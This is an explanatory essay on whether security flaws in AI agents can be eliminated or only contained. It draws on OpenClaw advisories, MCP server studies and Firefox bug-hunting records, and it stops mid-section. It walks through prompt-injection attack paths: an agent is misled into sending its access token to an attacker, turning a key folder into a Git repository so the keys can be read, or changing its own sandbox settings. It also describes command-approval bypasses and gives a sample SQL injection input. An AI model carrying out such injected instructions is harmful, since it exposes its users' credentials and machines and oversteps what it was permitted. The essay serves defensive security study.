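# Can security flaws in AI agents be eliminated, or only patched and contained?

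## AI agents, security flaws and four ways of dealing with a flaw

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A model on its own only produces text, such as an email or a line of code. In an agent, software can send the email or run the code. Developers have built agents that repair programs, operate a web browser and manage a mailbox. These agents work with their users' files, passwords and accounts, so a security flaw in an agent can do more harm than a chatbot's mistake. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of how agents fail, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

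Most of an agent is ordinary software, with the usual flaws. Text that the model reads, including text from strangers, can also mislead it, a weakness that older programs lack. Engineers and security agencies disagree about how many of these flaws anyone can remove for good, partly because people who say they have "dealt with" a flaw may mean four different things.

### From a request to an action

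Suppose a user types "summarise my inbox and answer the urgent ones". The sentence goes first to the agent framework, the ordinary code around the model. The framework assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next action. The user's sentence is a small part of that text, which also includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), whatever the user and the agent wrote earlier, and a list of tools, which are functions the model can ask the framework to run. A mail agent might have `list_messages`, `read_message` and `send_email`, each with a description in plain English and a specification of the arguments it takes.

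The model continues this text by first producing a request, in a fixed format, to run `list_messages` for unread messages only. Before anything happens to the mailbox, the framework checks that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right types and that the agent has permission to use the tool. Some tools also need the user's approval, but listing mail normally doesn't. The framework then uses the user's credentials to fetch the messages from the mail provider, adds their text to the context and runs the model again on the longer context.

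The model now has the messages in its context. One about a burst pipe at the user's flat looks urgent, unlike a newsletter, so the model requests `send_email` with the plumber's address and a reply. Because nobody can reliably recall a sent email, a careful framework shows the user the draft and waits for approval. The result ("sent") also goes into the context. The loop continues until the model produces a summary for the user instead of another tool request.

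Syed and colleagues define an agentic system by much the same steps: it receives a broad goal, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results, revises its plan and repeats. They add the condition that people check on the system far less often than it acts. In the example, the user sees only one draft, and the agent may have taken a dozen steps by then.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a set of equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, here the text of the emails, and updates its memory:

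$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$Z_{t-1}$ is the reasoning the model wrote at the previous step, and $E_{t-1}$ is the feedback from its last action. The model then draws new reasoning, and after it an action $A_t$, from two probability distributions:

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's learned parameters. Because the model's outputs are random draws, the same inbox can lead to different actions on different runs, and one successful test is weak evidence that the next will succeed. It matters more for security that no term in the equations represents who wrote each sentence. The user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as parts of one text. A developer can label the email as coming from outside, but the label is more text in the same context. This makes prompt injection possible,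 in which an outsider's text leads a model to act for the outsider and against its user.

### Tool servers, skills and memory

A developer doesn't have to write every tool an agent uses. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is an open standard that lets an agent use tools offered by other programs. In MCP, the agent application is called the host, and a program that offers tools is called a server. A server may run on the user's machine, for instance to give access to files, or on a company's computers, reached over the internet. The host gets a list of tools from each server and gives the model the combined list. When the model picks a tool, the host sends the request to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

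The Model Context Protocol (MCP) assigns most of the security work to the host. According to its *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces permissions, obtains consent and keeps the full conversation to itself, so a server receives only what it needs and cannot see into other servers. But a server's tool descriptions and results go straight into the context, and its list of tools may change over time.

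The standard also requires some safeguards and only recommends others. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers "must" validate what they receive and control access, but there "should" be a human who can refuse tool calls. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation. Two agents can therefore both conform to MCP even if one shows the user every email before sending it and the other shows none.

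A skill is a simpler device, a folder with a file of instructions for one kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *What are skills* explains that an agent at first loads only the name and description of each skill. It reads the full instructions into its context when a task seems to match, and it may then run scripts from the same folder. In Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the names and descriptions go into the system prompt, beside the developer's own instructions. Anyone who installs a stranger's skill therefore accepts both text that steers the model and code that may run on the machine.

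An agent's memory is whatever the framework stores between sessions and copies back into the context when it looks relevant. It lets the inbox agent remember that the user never answers recruiters. But a malicious sentence the agent stored in March can also reappear in the context in May, after the email that contained it is gone. Syed and colleagues list compromised information that carries over in this way among the risks that set agents apart from plain language models.

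All of this enlarges the attack surface. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this in its glossary entry *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An ordinary mail program already has such points in its login page and in the code that opens attachments. The inbox agent adds every tool server, every skill and the body of every message, which anyone who knows the user's address can write.

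### What counts as a flaw, and how people count flaws

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a property of a system that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit. The definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so if outsiders can get an agent to forward invoices, the agent has a flaw even if its owner never wrote a rule against it. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

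When someone finds a flaw in a published product, its maker will often issue an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and names the affected versions. Many advisories carry a CVE number, which identifies one specific vulnerability. Under the rules of the CVE Program, the international effort behind these numbers, a flaw can get a number whether or not a fix exists. Two flaws should get separate numbers if a programmer could fix them independently, and what remains after an incomplete fix can count as a new vulnerability. A total of CVE numbers is therefore closer to a count of separate repairs than to a count of kinds of mistake. The rules also forbid organisations from deciding whether to assign a number based on the type of technology alone, and they name artificial intelligence as an example, so flaws in agents can get numbers like any others.

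A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists flaw classes, which are families of vulnerabilities with the same cause. It held 956 weaknesses in October 2026, according to *News & Events* (2026) from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it. One entry, CWE-89, is SQL injection, which is among the oldest and best understood classes. Programmers have tried every kind of remedy on it.

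### Four remedies for SQL injection

Those remedies are of four kinds. Elimination makes a stated class of flaw impossible under stated assumptions. Patching removes one known flaw by changing the program. Hardening makes an attack succeed less often without ruling it out, and containment limits what the attacker gains when an attack succeeds.

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. Suppose a bank's website has a page that takes a customer's name and shows the balance. The program builds its query by pasting the name between two quotation marks:

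```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

A standard hostile input, which also appears in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* (OWASP is a foundation that publishes guidance on software security), is `tom' or '1'='1`. Pasted into the same place, it produces this:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early, so the database treats the rest of what the attacker typed into the form as part of the command. Since '1'='1' is true for every row, the database returns every customer's balance.

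**Hardening.** A programmer might add a filter that rejects any name containing the word "or" between two spaces. The attacker replaces a space with a tab. The programmer then rejects all quotation marks, which also blocks legitimate names such as O'Brien. This doesn't protect a query elsewhere on the site that looks up an account by number, because numbers need no quotation marks and `17 or 1=1` gets through. Escaping, a more careful variant, marks each special character so that the database treats it as an ordinary one. OWASP strongly discourages it as "frail" and will not guarantee that it stops every injection. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (CISA and FBI, 2024), a US government alert to software makers, grants that cleaning the input may prevent some attacks, but calls such techniques brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to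 bypass.

**Patching.** Somebody reports the flaw in the balance page, and the bank's programmers rewrite that page. They leave the other forty pages that paste text into queries unchanged. A real case from February 2026 is CVE-2026-25513, a flaw in the open-source accounting program FacturaScripts. Its programming interface pasted the caller's sorting instructions into its queries until version 2025.81 fixed the flaw. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists 28,615 vulnerabilities in the same class.

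**Elimination.** The programmer writes the query with a gap in it and sends the name separately:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

This is a parameterised query. The programmer fixes all the SQL code first, and the name is added afterwards as a value for the gap. If the attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with exactly that name and finds none. Nothing the attacker types can change the command, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee every hostile input, as they would when writing a filter. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes this as solving the confusion of data and instructions at its root.

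The guarantee depends on the database engine, and the library that connects the program to it, handling parameters correctly. Both belong to the trusted base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its security guarantee to hold. Parameters can also stand only for values, not for the name of a table or column or the direction of a sort. For those, OWASP recommends that the program choose from options in its own code. For a sort, the program reduces the user's choice to a yes or no and adds "ascending" or "descending" itself. The FacturaScripts flaw was in a part of SQL where parameters cannot be used. A team that uses parameters wherever SQL accepts them still needs a second rule for the places where it does not.

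A parameterised query also does not stop Tom from typing Anna's name into the bank's form. If the page then shows Anna's balance, the program has a different class of flaw, missing authorisation, and needs a check that limits Tom to his own account. Elimination always applies to a stated class of flaw, so a program without that class can still have many flaws of other classes.

**Containment.** The bank can give the balance page a database account that can only read names and balances. An injection would still expose the balances, but the attacker could not change them, delete the table or read passwords stored elsewhere in the database. OWASP recommends restricted accounts even to developers who have adopted one of the main defences, partly because attackers do not always need injection and can, like Tom, swap one legitimate value for another. A restricted account also limits the damage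 from flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Why the class is still here

MySQL, a widely used database, has offered prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterised queries, since 2004, and practically every programming language supports something similar. Yet SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. CISA and the FBI wrote their alert after attackers had used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. Prepared statements work only where programmers use them, and databases still accept queries that a program has pasted together, so a single shortcut by one programmer brings this class of flaw back into the product. The two agencies therefore ask manufacturers to take the choice away from programmers, with libraries that make the safe method the default and automatic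 checks on new code before it joins the product.

David C gives a more optimistic history, in which SQL injection peaked around 2010, a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. This is compatible with MITRE's ranking, because MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) draws on 39,080 CVE records covering every sort of product, and a CVE record exists whether millions of people run the product or a few dozen. MITRE's list also gives the number of flaws of each class that appear in a catalogue of vulnerabilities attackers have used. The number is four for SQL injection and twenty for the related class in which user text becomes a command to the operating system.

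### Several questions in one

"Can security flaws be eliminated?" can be a question about one flaw or a whole class of flaws. The bank can fix the flaw in its balance page in an afternoon, but to remove the class it must change every query and keep future programmers from pasting user input into new ones. The question can also be about one program or all programs, since a careful company may never suffer another SQL injection while the industry records thousands more. Or it can be about harm, since a customer whose money is safe may not much care whether the bank fixed the flaw or only made sure that attackers could reach nothing valuable through it. People who give opposite answers are sometimes answering different questions, and this happens easily with agents because they combine ordinary code with a model.

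The main positions differ in how they would deal with flaws. In *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post about using AI to find bugs in its Firefox browser, Mozilla argues that the defects in such software are finite and that defenders can now expect to find them all. CISA and the FBI want manufacturers to eliminate whole classes of flaws by design instead of fixing them case by case. Some researchers train models to put their developers' and users' instructions above anything in the material they read. Others accept that a model may be misled and design the surrounding code so that certain actions remain impossible even then. Another group worries mainly about delay, because a fix protects nobody until users install it and attackers can read advisories too. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a remedy comparable to the parameterised query, that developers can only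 make it rarer and less harmful, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

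## Ordinary software flaws in agent programs

The framework around a model is ordinary software. If agents inherit the defects of such software, security advisories for agent frameworks should describe many familiar mistakes. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, has enough advisories to check this. People install it on their own computers and instruct it through messaging apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files and operate a browser with the user's permissions.

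### What 470 advisories describe

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, security researchers filed 470 advisories against OpenClaw. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted them by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation takes place, and mapped each part to the stages of an attack where its flaws are useful. For selected cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix rather than relying only on the advisories' summaries.

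A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of the month, while maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more arrived by mid-April.

| Part of OpenClaw | Its job | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may connect | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from 15 platforms and check the sender | 119 | 25.3% |
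| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's requests | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines tools to a sealed-off environment | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Load extensions that other people wrote | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

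Software was doing most of these jobs before language models existed. Any chat server has to authenticate callers, and any web host has to keep one customer's program out of another's files. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. The model's context, which has no real counterpart in older programs, accounts for 11 of the 470.

The shares vary between counts. In an earlier count of 190 advisories, from February, the command policy had the most with 46 and the gateway had 40, so the order may partly reflect where researchers were looking. The table also shows where each flaw is, but not how an attacker reaches it. A missing check in the gateway may be useless to an attacker who hasn't first misled the model.

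### Judging a command by its text

Many of the 77 command-policy advisories come from the mistaken premise that a program can tell whether a shell command is safe by reading it. A shell is the program that turns a typed line such as `sort names.txt` into a running program. It first joins broken lines, removes quotation marks, fills in variables, and may run a nested command and insert the result. Lines that look different can therefore end up as the same command, and a line that looks harmless can contain a second command. The program that the shell starts then applies its own rules to the options it receives.

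OpenClaw keeps a list of commands its user has approved. Its code checked each new command by splitting the text into pieces and comparing them with the entries on the list. Between 22 and 24 February, the maintainers closed three ways around this check that researchers had reported as separate bugs.

One bypass used a line break. When a backslash is followed by a line break inside double quotes, the shell deletes both and joins the remaining text. An attacker could therefore split the symbol that opens a nested command across two lines. OpenClaw's check did not detect the nested command, but the shell rejoined the symbol and ran the command.

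Another flaw involved busybox, a single program that contains many small utilities and runs the one named by the first word after "busybox". When a user permanently approved a command that ran through busybox, OpenClaw recorded busybox itself as approved. Later commands could then use busybox to open a shell and run anything. OpenClaw already had code to identify what was being run through some programs whose purpose is to start other programs, but that code did not cover busybox, and the maintainers had to write a new module for it.

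The remaining bypass used an abbreviated option name. The `--compress-program` option of the `sort` utility makes it start another program. OpenClaw blocked only the option's full name, but GNU utilities, the standard ones on Linux, accept any unambiguous abbreviation, so `--compress-prog` passed the check and had the same effect.

These fixes resemble the filters against SQL injection, where a programmer blocks one spelling and the attacker finds another. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest instead starting the program for an approved command directly, with a list of separate arguments and no shell in between. Much like a parameterised query, this eliminates the flaws that come from the shell's rewriting. It would not have stopped the other two bypasses, because busybox and `sort` interpret their arguments themselves. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes command approvals, which are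 hardening in the terms of the SQL example, as guardrails that do not cover every way an interpreter can load code. It directs users who need a strong boundary to sandboxing, which is containment.

### Identifying a sender by a name the sender can change

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can list the senders allowed to give it instructions. Nextcloud Talk, one of the supported messaging platforms, gives each account a permanent identifier and a display name that the account holder can change. OpenClaw accepted a sender if either one matched the list. If the owner had permitted the account with the identifier `alice`, a stranger on the same server could change their display name to "alice", and the agent would treat their messages as coming from a permitted person. This required no special access or technical skill.

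A variant of the same flaw affected access through Telegram. Each Telegram account has a fixed number and can also have a username, which the user can give up. If the agent's owner permitted `@alice` and Alice later gave up that name, whoever claimed it next got her access to the agent. OpenClaw had a test confirming that a permitted username worked, and the fix reversed the test's expected result.

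Thirteen advisories in the February count had this cause, affecting Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, iMessage and other platforms. OpenClaw had separate code for each platform, and different developers had repeatedly chosen the readable name over the permanent identifier. The fixes mostly removed code. For Nextcloud Talk, the maintainers deleted the display name from the function that checks the sender, so that later code relying on a name match would fail to compile. For Telegram, they also supplied a tool to convert usernames in existing settings into account numbers, because the fix would otherwise have locked out legitimate users.

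Elimination is more feasible here than for shell commands. If every channel has to use one shared function that accepts only permanent identifiers, nobody can get in by renaming themselves. This eliminates the flaw, provided that the platform never reassigns an identifier and that the message really comes from the platform. The second condition has failed in practice. Ten advisories in the February count concerned channels that accepted incoming messages without properly verifying the platform's cryptographic signature.

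### Flaws between layers

Other OpenClaw flaws become dangerous only in combination. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one attack that uses three of them, none of which the maintainers had rated critical.

1. A tool accepted a gateway address as one of its arguments. If the model supplied an attacker's address, for instance because a web page had misled it, OpenClaw would try to connect there.
2. OpenClaw sent its access token as part of opening any such connection. The attempt alone was enough to give the attacker the token.
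3. With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway as an operator. Operators could run commands, and the same route let them edit the list of approved commands. The attacker could add a program to the list and have it run on the user's machine.

Fixing any one of these flaws blocks this attack path, and the maintainers fixed all three. But the attack broke the rule that only the owner decides which programs may run, and no single layer is responsible for that rule. The tool code received an address but could not determine what a leaked token would make possible, and the code for editing approvals received a valid token with no record of how the caller had obtained it. Even a perfect check on addresses would not help if an attacker found another way to steal a token. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore propose that each request carry a record of who started it, and that one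 checkpoint between the layers decide whether that person or program may make it. They do not build or test this design.

The sandbox's security similarly depended on other components. OpenClaw runs some tools inside a Docker container, which normally keeps them away from the rest of the machine, but it passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings, for example through a malicious plugin, could give the container access to Docker's control channel, then use it from inside to start a new container with the machine's whole disk attached. Docker was working as documented. The fix added 691 lines of code, including a list of locations that a container may never reach, and it depends on that list being complete.

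*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of OpenClaw's source code, gives more examples of how parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together. A harmless skill does not make the system safe if OpenClaw runs the skill's setup code before checking permissions, nor does a model's refusal of a dangerous request if the code that reads the model's answer drops the refusal.

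The pattern also occurs inside a single tool server. Anthropic publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their files. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the server's `git_init` tool, which would create a repository in any folder the caller named. An attacker who could influence the agent could have it turn the folder with the user's private login keys into a repository. Two other tools, one that stages files and one that displays staged changes, would then return the keys as text. A rule confining these later calls to that repository would not catch the theft, because they never leave it. The mistake is in the earlier `git_init` call, which doesn't reveal the keys by itself.

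### The same mistakes in MCP servers

Two studies have collected published vulnerabilities in MCP software. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE records up to February 2026 and found 119 matches, many of them irrelevant because "MCP" has other meanings in chip packaging and industrial control. They kept 24, of which 11 concerned servers and the rest client programs and developers' libraries. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ran a similar search at about the same time, found 116 records and kept 35, all for open-source servers. They added 18 more from projects' public issue pages, for a total of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

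The two studies selected very different cases from nearly the same records, which is a reason not to rely on their exact percentages. Because the records overlap, neither study independently confirms the other. Command injection, the operating-system counterpart of SQL injection, is the most common mistake in both, with 7 of 24 cases in one and 27 of 53 in the other. Path traversal, in which a file name contains steps such as `../` that lead out of the permitted folder, is second, with 5 and 9 cases.

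Shi and colleagues group these with related flaws as "taint-style", meaning that unchecked input passes through the program to a dangerous function. This describes 43 of their 53 cases. In a sample of 24 cases, He and colleagues trace 18 to insufficient input checking. None of the six cases they examine closely needed a new attack technique. They rate 21 of the 24 as critical or high severity, which they tentatively attribute to the privileged access that MCP servers often have. Their sample can't be used to tell whether matters are improving, because 20 of the records give only a year.

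Repairs were slow and fairly large. In the cases Shi and colleagues could follow, maintainers took an average of 37.3 days after public disclosure to fix a flaw, and the average fix changed about 204 lines in three or four files. Unfixed vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Of 41 repairs, four left the flaw exploitable. One disputed repair was to Markdownify, a server that fetches web pages and converts them to plain text. It would fetch any address, including pages on the user's private network. The developer added a filter to block private addresses, but a user pointed out that the filter had inherited the known weaknesses of the project it came from.

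A single small product can need repeated patches, as Anthropic's Git server did. Version 2025.9.25 removed `git_init`. Version 2025.12.17 fixed a command injection and a faulty check on repository paths. Version 2026.1.14 stopped the staging tool from picking up files outside the repository. All four flaws, including the one in `git_init`, involved arguments that the server had not properly checked.

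Scans of many servers suggest that the published cases are a small part of the total. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated code scanners found at least one recognised weakness in 191 of 222 open-source Python servers, though some of these findings will be false alarms or impossible to exploit. A scan by Huang and colleagues, limited to file access, flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers. They then ran selected tools against planted secret files and confirmed that 150 were vulnerable. This second figure counts tools rather than servers, and covers only software that would start on the team's own machines. In 144 of the 150 cases, a plain, undisguised file path was enough.

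Huang and colleagues also suggest that the mistake keeps coming back because the official MCP library for TypeScript has no built-in function for keeping a path inside a folder, so each developer writes one, and many get it wrong. OpenClaw's messaging channels had the same problem with senders' names. A shared default can help everyone at once, as CISA and the FBI argued about SQL. After He and colleagues' sample period began, the TypeScript library turned on protection by default against an attack that lets a malicious web page reach a server on the user's own machine. Every project that installed the new version got the protection without its developers writing any code.

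### What the advisories leave out

OpenClaw is an unusual program. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a weekend project that one developer released in November 2025. By 3 March 2026 it was the most-starred software project on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share code, and by late April it had more than 1,800 contributors. In its early months as a community project it had no security response team. Code written that fast probably has more flaws than most, and its popularity draws more people to look for them, so OpenClaw's 470 advisories in eleven weeks are weak evidence of how many flaws a less popular framework, developed more slowly, would have.

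The kinds of flaw are better evidence than the number of flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software, covering 133 packages. The most frequent classes were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, and the study found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models. Nearly all of these advisories predate the OpenClaw ones, so OpenClaw's peculiarities cannot explain the pattern.

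A harder problem is that advisories record only what maintainers accept as bugs. Under OpenClaw's rules for handling reports, a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Otherwise, the maintainers close the report without action. That would include a report of an email that talks the agent into forwarding a file it may legitimately read. The rule is reasonable for managing bug reports, because there is often no line of code to correct. But it means that the 2.3% in the table is a share of accepted repairs, not a measure of how often attackers could mislead the model.

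Even when a flaw has an advisory, the label can leave out the model's part in it. Shifat and colleagues read 100 advisories by hand to determine how an attack would reach each flaw. They found prompt injection in 18 and excessive permissions for the model in 20, often together with other problems. One advisory, for the spacy-llm library, is correctly labeled "code injection", but the label doesn't show that the attack arrives through the templates the program uses to build its prompts.

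The advisories are therefore strong evidence that agents inherit the defects of ordinary software. They can't show that these defects make up most of an agent's weaknesses, because the process that produces advisories filters out many of the other weaknesses.

### Old flaws that an agent makes worse

Some of these defects are old kinds of software flaw, such as a password written into the source code or a pattern-matching routine that an attacker can send into near-endless work. They are as bad in an agent as anywhere else, and attackers can exploit many flaws in MCP servers without involving a model.

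Other flaws matter more in agents because of who supplies the input. For example, a small script might pass its arguments to Git without checking them. If only a programmer uses it, on their own machine, the missing check does little harm, since the programmer can run any command anyway. Once the script becomes an agent's tool, the model fills in the arguments, perhaps after reading a stranger's bug report. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, letting only the owner message the agent doesn't prevent this, because web pages, emails and pasted logs can carry instructions too. The script's unchecked input can therefore come indirectly from anyone whose text the agent reads.

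Of the 53 server vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, 40 are triggered when the model calls a tool. To test whether a model would pass on hostile input, they wrote 792 malicious prompts aimed at real vulnerable tools and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without any defence, 56.6% of the attempts succeeded. Current models may do much better, since this was one old model and the prompts used known tricks for getting round refusals. Still, the result shows that a tool's author cannot count on the model to screen out bad arguments. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions in the study give the model any security guidance.

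Zhang and colleagues regard the flaws in OpenClaw as ordinary faults that the agent's access to the user's machine makes more dangerous. Their experiments suggest that the flaws also occur in unfamiliar places. On 217 advisories published after they finished their detection rules, the standard rules of the widely used code scanners Semgrep and CodeQL caught 21.7% and 13.8%, respectively. Rules written for agents, which check places such as the code that loads skills, caught 66.8% and 75.1%. The new rules also raise many false alarms on current code, and the gain may be smaller elsewhere because the earlier and later advisories all come from OpenClaw.

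How far an attack gets depends on the surrounding code as well as the model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a hosted service built on OpenClaw. Attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded in 8% of cases in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw. The gap is wide, though each percentage rests on few trials because the 205 test cases were spread over 13 kinds of attack.

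In a few cases, a missing check counts as a flaw only because a model is present. OpenClaw's agent can change the program's settings through a tool reserved for the owner, and a guard was supposed to keep the agent away from sensitive ones. OSV's *OpenClaw* entry, in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that the guard omitted several, including the sandbox rules and the gateway's login settings, so a misled model could change them permanently. The owner may edit those settings by hand, but OpenClaw's security model does not treat the agent as trusted, even when it acts in the owner's name. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the omission. By version 2026.4.23, according to OSV (2026), the developers had replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones.

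That repair works whether or not the model has been misled, and so does a properly fixed tool. Anthropic's Git server now rejects files from outside the repository, so an injected instruction to stage a private key from elsewhere on the disk fails even if the model tries to carry it out. The check doesn't protect files inside the repository that the user didn't want shared.

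## Whether ordinary flaws can be driven to zero

The repair to Anthropic's Git server removed one flaw from one program. To try to eliminate all of a program's flaws, developers can search for every bug, use a language or design in which certain bugs cannot occur, or prove mathematically that the code does what it should. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from software other than AI agents. The Firefox browser is a useful case because, like an agent framework, it has to handle whatever strangers send it, and its developers have published unusually detailed records.

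### Mozilla's argument

In April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla concluded that defenders can now win outright, by an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers have had the advantage because automated tools found only some bugs. These tools were mainly fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs. Skilled people found further bugs by reading the code, but slowly. An attacker could afford to spend months on this, since one bug was enough.
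2. The new model closes the gap. Mozilla has met no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't.
3. There is no deeper layer of bugs waiting for a still better model. An elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271, and Firefox is modular, built so that people can reason about whether it is correct.
4. The defects are therefore finite, and defenders can find them all.

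Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said in an interview that, as far as Mozilla can tell, the automated techniques cover the full space of bugs that cause vulnerabilities. Jacobs quotes the interview in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*.

Any fixed program has finitely many defects, but that doesn't mean anyone can find them all. The second premise doesn't establish this either, because it is about kinds of bug. A model that can find every kind may still miss one bug in ten of each kind, and nobody would know which. Mozilla's system, for example, directs the model to one part of the code, tells it that there is a bug there, and asks for a test case that triggers it. A test case that crashes the browser proves that a bug exists. When the model returns nothing, the code may be clean or the model may have missed something. Edsger Dijkstra observed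 more than fifty years ago that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) is more cautious than the original argument, which was published two weeks earlier. The team had not found all the latent bugs in Firefox, though it was pleased with its progress.

### What later releases show

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. If the supply of bugs were running out, later monthly totals should fall.

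The number of security flaws fixed in each Firefox release has fallen, but not close to zero. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, released in late October. Of these, 108 were high severity, and thirteen allowed an escape from the sandbox that confines each website. Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) reports more than 100 security fixes in Firefox 160, released on 10 November, and International Business Times Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules* (2026) reports 110 in Firefox 161, released on 24 November.

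Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group the memory bugs its own staff found under a single CVE number and now publishes each one separately. The advisory for Firefox 150 had only 41 CVE entries for several hundred bugs, so comparing CVE counts over time would make Firefox seem to have got much worse. April's figure of 423 is a better baseline because it counted individual bugs. On that rough comparison, Mozilla fixed about half as many bugs in November as in April, which is still several times the monthly rate of 2025.

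Of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, Mozilla's own team reported 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). All of OpenAI's were high severity. So six months into the most intensive search any browser has had, outsiders using a different model were still finding serious flaws that Mozilla had not fixed. In July, Mozilla had also fixed two critical flaws for which exploit code was already public, though it knew of no attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026).

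None of this refutes the prediction. Mozilla never said the work would be over by November, and better models should find bugs that weaker ones missed. But a release total mixes bugs that have been in the code for twenty years with bugs added last month, and only the old ones can run out.

### Are bugs sparse or dense?

Security researchers argued about this long before language models could read code. In a 2014 speech, Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one flaw can use another, and finding bugs one by one achieves little. Earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla found no good evidence that years of bug-hunting had depleted the supply of flaws in the products he examined.

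In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. They traced each vulnerability reported across fifteen releases, spanning seven and a half years, to the version that introduced it. They found that 62% were "foundational", meaning present when the study began. People reported these flaws less often as the years passed, which suggests that fewer remained, although people may also have been looking less hard. The decline was slow, and half of the foundational flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point. OpenBSD is a favourable case, but the study is still decent evidence that old code can become more secure with age.

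The overlap between independent searches gives another way to estimate what is left. Suppose one team finds $n_1$ bugs, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same. If both searched at random, the total would be about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

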